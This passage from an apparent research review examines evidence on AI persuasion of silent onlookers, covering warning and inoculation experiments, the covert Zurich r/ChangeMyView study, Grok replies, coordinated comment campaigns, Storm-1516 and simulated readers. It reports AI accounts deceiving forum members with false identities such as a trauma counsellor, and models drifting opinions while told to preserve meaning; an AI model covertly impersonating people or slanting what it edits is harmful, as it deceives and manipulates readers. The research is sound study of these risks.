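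That may help explain why labels had so little effect in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. They had 1,601 Americans read GPT-4o's argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

Support rose by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed that rise by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), even though about 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The word "expert" may have reassured readers, so a label without it could have a different effect. The researchers also chose issues on which few people had firm opinions.

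Earlier research on labels is mixed. Noels and colleagues describe one experiment in which people rated arguments labeled as AI less persuasive than identical arguments labeled as human, though such ratings don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings about microtargeting had no meaningful effect. Microtargeting means choosing or writing messages to suit a person's characteristics. In three studies, 666, 432 and 669 people rated British political advertisements from Facebook. Each person saw five that did not match their personality and ten that did, and five of the matching ones came with a pop-up about microtargeting.

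People rated the matched advertisements as more persuasive, with or without the pop-up. Each study had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% reduction in those ratings, so the pop-up probably had little effect on them. But Carrella and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's political opinions changed. A pop-up that made people wary of every advertisement would have been hard to detect, because the studies compared each person's ratings with and without it.

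A warning about persuasion itself was more effective. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with a model that was trying to change their political views. In one experiment, participants discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and in the other, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue.

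Averaged across topics as a percentage, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37 to 59%). In points on the 100-point scale, the reduction was smaller than that suggests. It averaged 2.06, while people who got no warning moved by an average of 8.42:

2.06 ÷ 8.42 ≈ 0.24

The two averages weight the topics differently, and the AI was more persuasive on some topics than on others, so "about half" is less certain than its confidence interval implies. Telling people which side the AI would argue for added no detectable protection.

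The warning did not measurably reduce people's trust in generative AI, which is some evidence that it didn't make them more suspicious in general. But every participant talked with an AI that was trying to persuade them, so this isn't the test that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham asked for. The experiment could not show whether the warning would also make people ignore a balanced or accurate AI.

These participants were also talking with the AI, so once warned, they could ask it what it had left out. The same warning might do less for an onlooker in the bus-lane thread, who cannot ask and will already have seen that the account is taking a side. Schmid and colleagues did find in 2020 that a warning could help a silent audience, though less than a live rebuttal did.

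The test closest to technique-based inoculation against AI-written falsehoods found no clear average benefit. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified 48 persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and grouped them into 13 kinds, such as appeals to fear or authority. They randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five briefings, including one with no content. The full briefing described the 13 kinds, gave people practice at spotting them and reminded them that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false.

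Each person used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate 7 true claims and 13 false ones written by GPT-4o. The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but this difference could be due to chance. The gap grew by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims about unfamiliar topics and by 0.04 points for claims about familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was almost identical under all five briefings, so this training did not make people more suspicious in general.

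When GPT-4o-mini answered as simulated Americans, the same briefing widened the gap by 1.29 points, more than five times the estimate for real people. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more doubtful of true claims when it was given the strategies without the reminder that their use doesn't prove a claim false. Guo and colleagues found no such effect in people. Developers who tested inoculation only on models could therefore overestimate how much it protects people or how suspicious it makes them.

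None of these AI experiments gave people a weakened version of an argument, along with its refutation, before an AI presented the full argument. McGuire's complete method could work better than a label or a warning, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

### Using preparation in an evaluation

An evaluation could measure how much preparation protects onlookers by randomly assigning them to two conditions at once: whether they receive an inoculation message, and whether they see the AI account's replies. Suppose average support for the bus lanes then comes out like this, on a scale from 0 to 100:

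| Onlookers | Thread without the AI's replies | Thread with the AI's replies | Effect of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| Prepared | 48 | 51 | 3 |

protection = 6 − 3 = 3 points

Comparing only the people who saw the replies would give 56 − 51 = 5 points, which overstates the protection because the inoculation message lowered support by 2 points even among people who saw no replies. The message in the climate experiment by Maertens and colleagues also seems to have persuaded people as well as protecting them.

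The evaluation should include sound arguments as well as misleading ones. Otherwise an audience that learned to ignore the AI would look well protected. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* is a useful model because it includes true and false statements on both sides of the issue. Inoculation that directed people's attention to accuracy slightly improved their judgement of false statements for delaying climate action, but not of the other three kinds. For the bus lanes, using accurate and misleading arguments on both sides would show whether people had become more discerning, more suspicious of everything or more hostile to one side.

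To measure how the inoculation's effect fades, evaluators could show the thread to separate groups a day, a week and a month after the inoculation, since testing the same people repeatedly might refresh their memory. Each group would need a comparison group of uninoculated participants tested after the same delay.

Inoculated people might pass the refutation to people in the control group, and this post-inoculation talk would make the experiment underestimate the effect of inoculation. For example, if inoculation reduced the AI's effect by 4 points among those who received it, and their conversations reduced it by 1 point in the control group, the experiment would find a difference of only 3 points.

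Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning whole forums instead of individuals. In some forums, half the members would receive the inoculation message, and in others nobody would. Comparing untreated members of the first set with members of the second would show whether protection spreads to people who never saw the message.

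## AI-written arguments observed on public platforms

People on public platforms choose what to read, so studies there avoid the artificial attention of a laboratory. But researchers usually see only what people post, like or search for, and most onlookers do none of these in response to an argument.

### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum whose posts OpenAI used in its own tests. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, each randomly assigned one of three kinds of reply. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the preliminary results.

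For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model picked the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. A comment succeeded if it earned a delta, the forum's mark for a comment that has changed someone's view.

| Comments | What the AI had to work with | Share that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post's title and text | 17% (12 to 23%) |
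| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model | 18% (13 to 25%) |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5 to 14%) |
| Human | – | 3% (2 to 3%) |

Tailoring arguments to a poster's personal details, such as age or politics, made almost no difference, so an operator trying to reach onlookers would lose little by leaving those details out. Tailored arguments might also have put off other readers.

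The comparison with humans is weaker than the comparison between the AI conditions, because human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. The researchers also dropped posts that were later deleted, which left only 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 of those 478 comments earned a delta. Even if none of the comments on deleted posts had earned one, the AI's success rate would have been

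70 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 6.6%

That is still more than twice the human rate, so the missing posts can't explain the whole lead.

### What deltas and upvotes measure

*Can AI Change Your View?* describes the delta as an award from the original poster, the person who started the thread. In NPR's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI*, the reporter Tom Bartlett described it more loosely, as marking whatever changes your mind. Even if other readers can award deltas, they have to write a comment to do so, which means a delta never comes from a silent onlooker.

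Deltas also don't measure how many posters changed their minds only because of the AI. A poster who was ready to reconsider might have given a delta to the next good human comment. A control group of posts that got no AI reply would have shown whether the AI increased the number of posters who changed their minds or just received deltas that would otherwise have gone to human commenters.

Upvotes show that people besides the original posters read the AI comments and approved of them. The accounts gained more than 10,000 points of comment karma, or about nine points for each post they answered. Comment karma is a reputation score that rises when users upvote a comment.

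Upvotes don't show whether an AI-written argument changed anyone's beliefs. For example, an AI account's reply in a thread about bus lanes might get ten upvotes, all from people who already supported the lanes, and change nobody's mind. A reply in another thread might persuade ten opponents who don't vote, and would look like a failure if judged by upvotes.

### Consent and false identities

The forum's members had not agreed to take part. The researchers had approval from their university's ethics committee and planned to tell the forum afterwards. When they did, members were outraged. According to NPR, they were angry partly because the AI had used false identities, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers first defended the experiment, then apologised, promised not to repeat it and said they would not publish the final results.

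The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. A story about working as a trauma counsellor may persuade people because they trust the speaker's experience, and the preliminary results don't separate this effect from the strength of the arguments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the deception makes the study more realistic, since people who misuse AI will lie too. That is a fair point about covert accounts, but the success rates may not apply to an account that is open about being an AI.

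### Calling on Grok

Grok's replies on X come from an account that everyone can identify as an AI. Bobek and colleagues sorted the requests they collected by purpose:

| What the user wanted from Grok | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Information | 36.6% |
| A check on whether something was true | 17.8% |
| An opinion, or help in a debate | 12.5% |
| Humour | 9.9% |
| An explanation, summary or translation | 4.4% |

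The rest included casual chat, images and a few attempts at harassment. About 77% of users called on Grok only once in the data, and those who returned were more likely to want a debate. Most replies therefore weren't attempts to win an argument, though a factual answer can still change a reader's mind. Bobek and colleagues cite another study in which Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers only about 54% of the time, so some answers could lead readers to false beliefs.

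The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. X counts an impression when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it. But the median describes a typical reply, and most readers may be looking at an untypical one. Suppose 99 replies get 44 impressions each and one gets 100,000. The median is still 44, but the popular reply accounts for

100,000 ÷ (99 × 44 + 100,000) ≈ 96%

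of all impressions. An evaluator interested in onlookers would need the total and how it was distributed.

Grok may also change how people respond to a correction. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that called on Grok or used its answer. The false claims concerned elections, vaccines, climate change, immigration and mass shootings. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 self-written corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the person who posted them, compared with none of the Grok corrections.

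Zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance. But Grok may not have caused it. Users chose when to call on Grok, and may have done so in calmer threads or when they were less angry. Some of the Grok corrections only asked whether a claim was true, which is less provocative than telling someone they are wrong. Caramancion also recorded only attacks on the user, so an insult aimed at Grok would not have counted.

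An experiment that randomly assigned volunteers either to call on Grok or to write their own corrections would separate these explanations. It would not show how the attacks affect onlookers. The milk experiment doesn't show this either, because it tested insults within a correction rather than attacks on the person making it.

Bobek and colleagues show what people ask Grok for and how many see the answers, while Caramancion shows how some participants behave after a correction. Neither study of Grok measured readers' opinions.

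### AI-written Community Notes

Through X's Community Notes system, volunteers write short corrections or added context for posts. A note appears only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Because X attaches the note to the post, it can reach more onlookers than a reply. X now lets AI systems write notes too.

DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes building a bot that watches for requests to check posts about American elections, looks for evidence and drafts a note. Several models check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before human raters see it. X runs the six AI writers that dominate its notes programme, so it supplies many of the corrections as well as the platform and the rules.

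Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes what an official has already said. Raters must also agree on a note before it appears. When influencers falsely claimed that the count in Los Angeles's mayoral election was rigged, both people and AI systems wrote notes, but none got enough support to appear.

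Data from Bobek and colleagues suggest that onlookers rarely see a note. Of 69,157 posts on which someone had called Grok, 4.9% received any note, and raters approved only 18.8% of the notes written. The first approved note typically appeared 21 hours after the post. These figures date from spring 2025 and mostly cover notes written by people, so AI may have made notes faster or more common since then.

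Raters' approval shows that people with different politics consider a note fair, but it doesn't measure persuasion, because the raters may have known the claim was false before they read the note. Comparing posts that have notes with posts that don't would also mislead, because the most divisive claims are the least likely to get notes.

### Who wrote the comments?

Covert AI accounts are harder to study than Grok because researchers first have to find them. The largest recent investigation, reported in Eurovision News Spotlight's *Manufactured debate*, looked for coordinated accounts in general. Nine European public broadcasters and programmes examined at least 17.5 million comments posted on their Instagram and Facebook accounts between April 2025 and March 2026.

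On 24 January 2026, more than 200 accounts posted an identical comment expressing hope that Iranian protesters would be harshly punished. They posted it on the Instagram page of Tagesschau, a German news programme, and over 190 of the copies appeared within one minute. Under a post by another German programme, ZDFheute, 153 of 414 comments repeated the same call for violence against the West.

The 200 copies of one sentence are strong evidence that software controlled some of the accounts, but not that AI wrote the text, because copying doesn't require a language model. An operator with a good model could give every account a different comment, and a search for duplicates would miss them. The investigation therefore can't show how common AI-written comments are.

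Coordinated accounts also don't have to be automated. The largest network supported Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, and most of the broadcasters judged that the majority of its accounts belonged to real Iranians abroad. *Influence Campaign and Bot Networks in Support of the Iranian Regime*, by IIBSA, a German institute that helped with the analysis, likewise lists automated networks, purchased reach and genuine-looking campaigns separately.

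Better evidence that AI wrote propaganda comes from DCWeekly.org, a Russian-backed news site. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports on a study, led by Morgan Wack of Clemson University, of nearly 23,000 of the site's articles. After the site's operators began using AI tools, they doubled their output, and the articles remained as persuasive as before. The study looked at articles, so the result may not apply to replies in someone else's argument.

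The cases differ in what they establish.

| Case | Were the accounts automated? | Did AI write the text? | Did readers change their minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment | Partly; researchers ran them | Yes | Some people who commented said so; silent readers unknown |
| Grok's replies | Yes, openly | Yes | Unknown |
| European broadcasters' comments | Some almost certainly | Unknown | Unknown |
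| DCWeekly.org | Not the question studied | Yes, after the operators adopted AI tools | Articles stayed as persuasive; effect on the site's own audience unclear |

Someone who read only the first column could easily take a large number of fake accounts for a large effect on opinion.

### Changing the subject

A campaign can also succeed by changing what people talk about, even if it changes no one's opinion. Researchers call this agenda setting. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, measured it in Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents stories about Ukraine and other targets.

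The campaign uses a method called narrative laundering. Its operators place a false story somewhere obscure, then move it through sources that look more trustworthy, including influencers they pay. Eventually, real people repeat the story without knowing where it came from.

The researchers followed 11 stories from July 2023 to December 2024 claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought luxuries such as yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned the couple and these goods together before, so the words worked like a dye that shows where water flows. For each story, the researchers compared every week after its release with the average of the four weeks before:

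change = share in that week − average share in the previous four weeks

The table gives average changes in percentage points.

| Share of posts or searches about the couple | Before | Week of release | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts containing a story's keywords | Under 0.1% | +7.6 | +0.9 | +1.6 (may be chance) |
| X posts implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 | −0.6 (may be chance) | −0.6 (may be chance) |
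| Google searches containing the keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

The second row matters because the false stories might simply have replaced other accusations. Instead, the total share of posts implying corruption rose by about two-thirds for a week. Spread over the 78 weeks of the study, the 11 releases added an average of

11 × 6.8 ÷ 78 ≈ 0.96 percentage points

which is nearly a tenth of the usual 10.2%. Each story faded quickly, and the operators kept the subject alive by releasing more.

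Fact-checkers responded to nearly every story, often quickly, but 10.3% of posts about the couple supported accusations of corruption and only 0.3% debunked them. An onlooker was therefore far more likely to see an accusation than a correction.

The study had no random assignment, so other news in the same weeks could have contributed to the increases. That is implausible for use of the keywords, which rose after all 11 releases, but more plausible for posts about corruption in general. A language model classified those posts and missed 42% of the ones that human coders identified as implying corruption. If it missed a similar share every week, the rise is still informative, but the percentages are too low.

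Google searches show that the campaign reached people beyond those who posted about it. Some of these searchers were probably onlookers, who leave few other traces. The searches don't show that people believed the story, since some may have searched because they doubted it.

In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill explains that getting people to talk could be enough because politicians may take a busy conversation as a sign of what voters think. Warren and colleagues note that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine, and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance repeated it when he was a senator. Onlookers could make the same mistake as politicians, which would change what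 they think the majority believes even if nobody's own opinion changed.

This research isn't about AI-written text, and sources disagree about how much the campaign relies on automation. Warren and colleagues cite a French government analysis of 77 Storm-1516 stories that found paid influencers but no widespread use of bot networks. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, says the campaign uses bot accounts and invented AI personas. When Warren and colleagues excluded the accounts with the fewest followers, which are more likely to be bots, the effects on X stayed about the same or grew.

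The campaign was still active in September 2026, when DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) described an attempt to undermine trust in the Baltic countries' ability to defend themselves. A language model could easily write such stories, but getting influential people to repeat them may be harder.

### The missing effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in elections and on social media and concluded that there are none. We might expect such effects if AI can out-argue champion debaters.

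Much of the evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of it. Republicans lost badly, and in key races the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had caused a late swing to the Republicans, the polls should have overestimated Democrats instead.

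One campaign used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% responded, and 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters contacted.

Tadepalli says covert operations have done no better. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also doubts that hundreds of fake accounts arguing for Nvidia's right to sell chips to China changed anyone's mind.

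Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar but more cautious view. Linch places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a median person and that of a median professional, such as a salesperson. In making this estimate, Linch gives more weight to AI's apparently small effects in the world than to contrived experiments. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and shaping whole movements as well as arguing, so an AI could beat debaters in a text chat and still rank below professionals overall.

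The election results are good evidence against a large effect that favoured one party. They say much less about small ones. Suppose AI arguments reached a fifth of voters and persuaded 2% of those to switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other, so the gap between them would change by

0.2 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points

That could decide a close race, but a four-point polling error, which could have many other causes, would hide it. The last polls would already reflect any persuasion that came before them. If both parties used AI equally well, the effects could cancel out even though many voters had changed their minds.

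Spending on AI-generated advertisements is also a poor measure of AI argument. An advertisement with AI-made images may use a script that a person wrote, and it may replace an ordinary one that would have worked just as well. The party that bought more AI-generated advertisements could also lose for reasons unrelated to AI.

The texting figures are more telling, because they show how the need for attention shrinks a laboratory effect. If everyone who responded had moved by 13 points, about as much as people did after talking with an AI in the 2026 debate experiments, the average across all the voters contacted would have been only

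0.017 × 13 ≈ 0.2 points

The eight-week field experiment likewise found far less persuasion than a required conversation produced.

But this calculation assumes that the 98.3% who didn't respond were unaffected. Some of them presumably read the first message, and it may have persuaded a few. A response rate measures how many people replied, so treating it as the size of the audience for a public thread would leave out nearly all the onlookers. Grok's typical reply, for example, gets no likes but appears on 44 screens.

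Low engagement is some evidence of low readership. Platforms tend to show people posts that others have already liked or answered, so an operation that has to reply to its own posts probably has few readers. View counts would measure how often the posts were displayed, but not whether they persuaded anyone.

People looking for AI persuasion on social media are more likely to notice clumsy accounts than skilled ones. The Zurich researchers reported that nobody on r/ChangeMyView voiced a suspicion that AI had written their comments, and Bartlett doubted that anyone would have known if the researchers had kept quiet. A feed full of obvious, ineffective bots may therefore also contain effective ones that nobody has spotted.

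Tadepalli and Linch are probably right that the large effects seen in laboratories have not carried over to public life so far. Their evidence can't distinguish a small effect on onlookers from none, because they don't compare similar people who did and didn't see the arguments. Public data can't easily provide that comparison, because the influence of most AI-written arguments is hard to trace. Warren and colleagues could trace Storm-1516 because almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and a Bugatti together before, but an AI account that defends bus lanes is hard to trace because it uses the same words as other supporters.

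## Simulated readers and models of opinion spread

Researchers can rarely tell from public data what similar people would have thought without seeing an argument. Simulated readers seem to offer a way around this problem. These are language models that researchers ask to respond to a message as a person would, often after describing that person's age, politics and other traits. An evaluator could create a thousand of them, show half of them the bus-lane thread with the AI account's replies and the other half the thread without those replies, and have an estimated treatment effect within hours. This costs little and exposes nobody to manipulation, which matters most when the arguments are false or dangerous.

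Many automated tests of persuasion use models in place of people, but they measure different things. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), the score may come from a simulated listener's reported belief, a model acting as judge, or a rule, such as checking whether a payment was made. These scores are useful estimates of human persuasion only if the models respond to arguments much as people do.

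### Simulated copies of real readers

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared 391 British adults with simulated copies of them. The participants rated their agreement, from −2 to 2, with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, they then read three comments from r/ChangeMyView, ranked them by how convincing they found them, and rated the statement again.

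Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, received the same statements and comments, along with each person's starting opinion, familiarity with the subject, demographic details and personality scores. Each model then predicted each person's new rating, which gave 1,173 pairs of real and simulated answers per model.

Five of the six models showed no detectable bias, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. GPT-5 Mini's average prediction was within about 0.01 points of the real average, yet its predictions for individuals missed by 0.82 points on average, on a scale four points long. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, missed by 0.64. People's opinions changed little overall, so a simulation that repeated the starting ratings might have looked fairly accurate too.

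Most of the models placed too many people at neutral. The simulated readers also changed their ratings more often than people did, but usually by less. Averages can hide this difference. If one real reader in ten moves by 2 points and two simulated readers in ten move by 1 point, the average movement is 0.2 points in both cases.

The models also failed to predict which comments each person would find convincing. The average correlation between a person's ranking and the simulated one was between −0.04 and 0.02. This is partly because people disagreed with one another, so even a model that perfectly predicted the average reader's ranking would predict individual rankings poorly.

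When the models had to guess people's starting opinions from their other details, all six got both the starting and the final opinions wrong. Leaving out the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference. An evaluator would therefore need to survey real people about their starting opinions first, which removes some of the saving.

Even these results may overstate the models' accuracy, because the comments were public and the models may have seen them, along with people's reactions, during training. The experiment also had no control group that read nothing, so it tested how well the models predicted changes in ratings, not how well they predicted a treatment effect.

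### Poster or observer

The role an evaluator gives a model can change its answer. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. Only one reply in each pair had earned a delta from the original poster. The models saw one reply at a time and judged whether it had changed the poster's mind. The instructions told the model either that it was the poster or that it was an impartial observer reading the exchange.

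In the first person, the models were right 54 to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They agreed with one another more than with the posters, so an evaluator can't validate a simulated reader by checking it against other models.

All eight predicted less persuasion as observers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed the most. In the first person, it wrongly rejected successful replies in 8.0% of all judgments and wrongly accepted unsuccessful ones in 37.6%. As an observer, it made these errors in 38.2% and 8.6% of judgments. Since half the replies had really succeeded, the share it judged persuasive was

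first person: 50 − 8.0 + 37.6 = 79.6%

observer: 50 − 38.2 + 8.6 = 20.4%

Its accuracy hardly changed, at 54% and 53%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is addressing them. In the first person, the reply is addressed to the model, so the model agrees with it. When the model is an observer, this tendency is weaker, and the model defaults to predicting that nobody changed their mind. People tend to have the opposite bias, the third-person effect, in which they expect messages to influence others more than themselves.

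The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and the forum's usual success rate may also contribute. In the Zurich researchers' comparison, only about 3% of human comments earned a delta. An observer who knew the forum well would therefore usually predict failure, but this sample contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so that would be a poor guess here.

In the observer version, the model judges whether the poster changed their mind, so the result concerns the conversation partner, though an evaluator might mistake it for a measure of onlookers. If the evaluator then used the first-person version for partners and the observer version for onlookers, Gemini's figures would make partners appear almost four times as easy to persuade (79.6 ÷ 20.4 ≈ 3.9), even though the instructions alone produced the gap.

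A better prompt would give the model an onlooker's starting opinion and ask what rating that onlooker would give after reading. But deltas record only what posters decided, so checking the answers would still require data from real onlookers.

Replies that introduced material missing from the original post did better with human posters, while replies that stayed close to the post did better with the models. An operator who used simulated readers to choose a reply for the bus-lane thread might therefore reject one that raised safety, which the resident had never mentioned but other readers cared about.

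### What moves a simulated reader

Other messages in a thread can shift a simulated opinion too. *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,821 Reddit conversations about the AI models DeepSeek, Claude and Llama. A language model predicted whether one user's view of the AI was negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). The researchers then rewrote the last message from another person, left everything the user had written unchanged, and asked for a new prediction.

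Rewording the message lowered the average by only 0.007. Adding supportive arguments raised it by 0.080, and replacing the message with a meme raised it by 0.088. The researchers also report the last two changes as increases of 44.8% and 49.3%, which sound much larger because the starting average was only 0.179.

Some sensitivity is desirable, since people also respond to new arguments, and the tiny effect of rewording is reassuring. But no people took part, so the audit can't show whether a meme would sway real readers as much as an argument would.

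Simulated readers may also follow the crowd too closely. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used 12 models to simulate 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other participants' ratings, and had a chance to change their own. In 11 of the models, the simulated people's changes of opinion followed others' ratings more closely than the real participants' changes did. The models were mostly small and are now dated, but the result is a reason to be wary of using simulated onlookers to measure the effect of likes.

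*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that repetition alone could persuade simulated people. Five leading models and a simple program each tried to persuade simulated people over four turns. The program only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. When an ordinary language model played the person, the program ranked second of the six persuaders.

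The researchers also built a simulator that tracks several linked beliefs and updates them by explicit rules. The program came last when tested against this simulator. The new simulator is more plausible in that respect, but it predicted real participants' beliefs only slightly better than the ordinary one, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145. Moore and colleagues treat that comparison as a pilot. Until a simulator has proved accurate at predicting real people's beliefs, a ranking of persuasive models may depend on which simulator the evaluator chose.

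### How opinions spread

An argument can also affect people who never read it, if those who did read it pass on their new opinion. Researchers study this with models of opinion spread, which are sets of equations and don't need a language model. In one classic version, DeGroot averaging, people repeatedly average the opinions around them. Each person gives a weight to everyone they listen to, usually including themselves, and the weights add up to 1:

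new opinion = sum of (weight × each person's current opinion)

According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), everyone ends up with the same opinion if each person can influence every other, directly or through others, and at least one person gives some weight to their own opinion.

Suppose three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Chloe, rate their support for the bus lanes at 20, 50 and 80. Each gives a weight of one-third to each of the three opinions, so after one round they all reach 50 and stay there. Now suppose Ana uses an AI writing assistant that makes every post sound 3 points more favourable than Ana really is. Ben and Chloe read the edited posts, while Ana knows what Ana really thinks. After the first round,

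Ana = (20 + 50 + 80) ÷ 3 = 50

Ben and Chloe = (23 + 50 + 80) ÷ 3 = 51

| Round | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 51 | 51 | 50.67 |
| 2 | 50.67 | 51.67 | 51.67 | 51.33 |
| 3 | 51.33 | 52.33 | 52.33 | 52 |

The average rises by two-thirds of a point in every round, so it would reach 70 after 30 rounds. If the AI had altered only Ana's first post, all three would have settled at 50.67.

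The endless climb is unrealistic. It happens because DeGroot's neighbours have nothing to hold them to their original opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model corrects this by giving each person's original opinion a permanent weight, λ, which researchers call stubbornness:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions they perceive

If λ is 0.2 for all three neighbours, the AI raises their average by about 2.7 points, and then the average stops rising. If λ is 0.5, the AI raises it by only about 0.7 points.

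### When AI edits everyone's messages

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) added AI editing to the Friedkin–Johnsen model and proved a theorem about when the network amplifies the effect of the editing. The theorem assumes that the AI edits every message, moving the opinion expressed part of the way towards a fixed position. It also assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and that each person's total influence on others equals others' total influence on them.

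Let m be the weight that the writer's own opinion keeps after editing. The one-off shift is how far the AI would move the average of everyone's original opinions by editing them once. Then

final shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

Suppose the average opinion starts at 50, the AI pulls messages towards 80, and m is 0.9. The one-off shift is 0.1 × (80 − 50) = 3 points. If λ is 0.2, the final shift is

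3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 8.6 points

If λ is 0.6, the resulting shift is about 1.9 points, smaller than the one-off shift. With this AI, the network amplifies the editing only if λ is below about 0.47. The mathematics is sound, but it can't show how stubborn real people are or whether they average opinions in this way.

The paper's experiments are separate from the theorem. In the first set, nine language models wrote or improved posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions expressed, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Automated classifiers scored the text of the posts, so the result doesn't show how the posts affected readers.

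The researchers then used the measured editing patterns in simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users. When 60% of users relied on the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. That maximum depends on the opinions and stubbornness levels the researchers chose for the simulated users.

They also tested "Explain this post", a feature on X that has Grok add context to a post for the reader. Using X's published instructions, they had Grok explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's claims supported the anti-abortion posts about 24 percentage points more often. The main cause was an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives, and without it the difference was no longer distinguishable from chance. One line in a platform's instructions could therefore slant the explanation an onlooker gets from the feature.

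None of these experiments measured whether anyone changed their mind. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* provides some evidence for the first step, persuading a reader, because AI-assisted paragraphs were more persuasive when the AI had distorted them more. But people were assigned the paragraphs to read, and the experiment did not test whether they would pass the opinion on.

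Silent onlookers also break one of the theorem's assumptions, because they take in other people's opinions but have no influence on the thread. The amplification formula therefore doesn't apply to a forum where most visitors only read. These visitors might still pass an opinion on outside the forum, but the thread would contain no record of it.

Filling such a network with language models would add another source of error. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, had groups of 20 simulated people exchange messages for 80 rounds. The groups usually came close to agreement, but DeGroot's formula correctly predicted their final position (for, neutral or against) only 32% of the time, about as often as guessing. They tended to drift against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when they started from the opposite position.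 A simulated public may therefore end up with the language model's opinion instead of the one real people would reach.

### Uses before and alongside a human study

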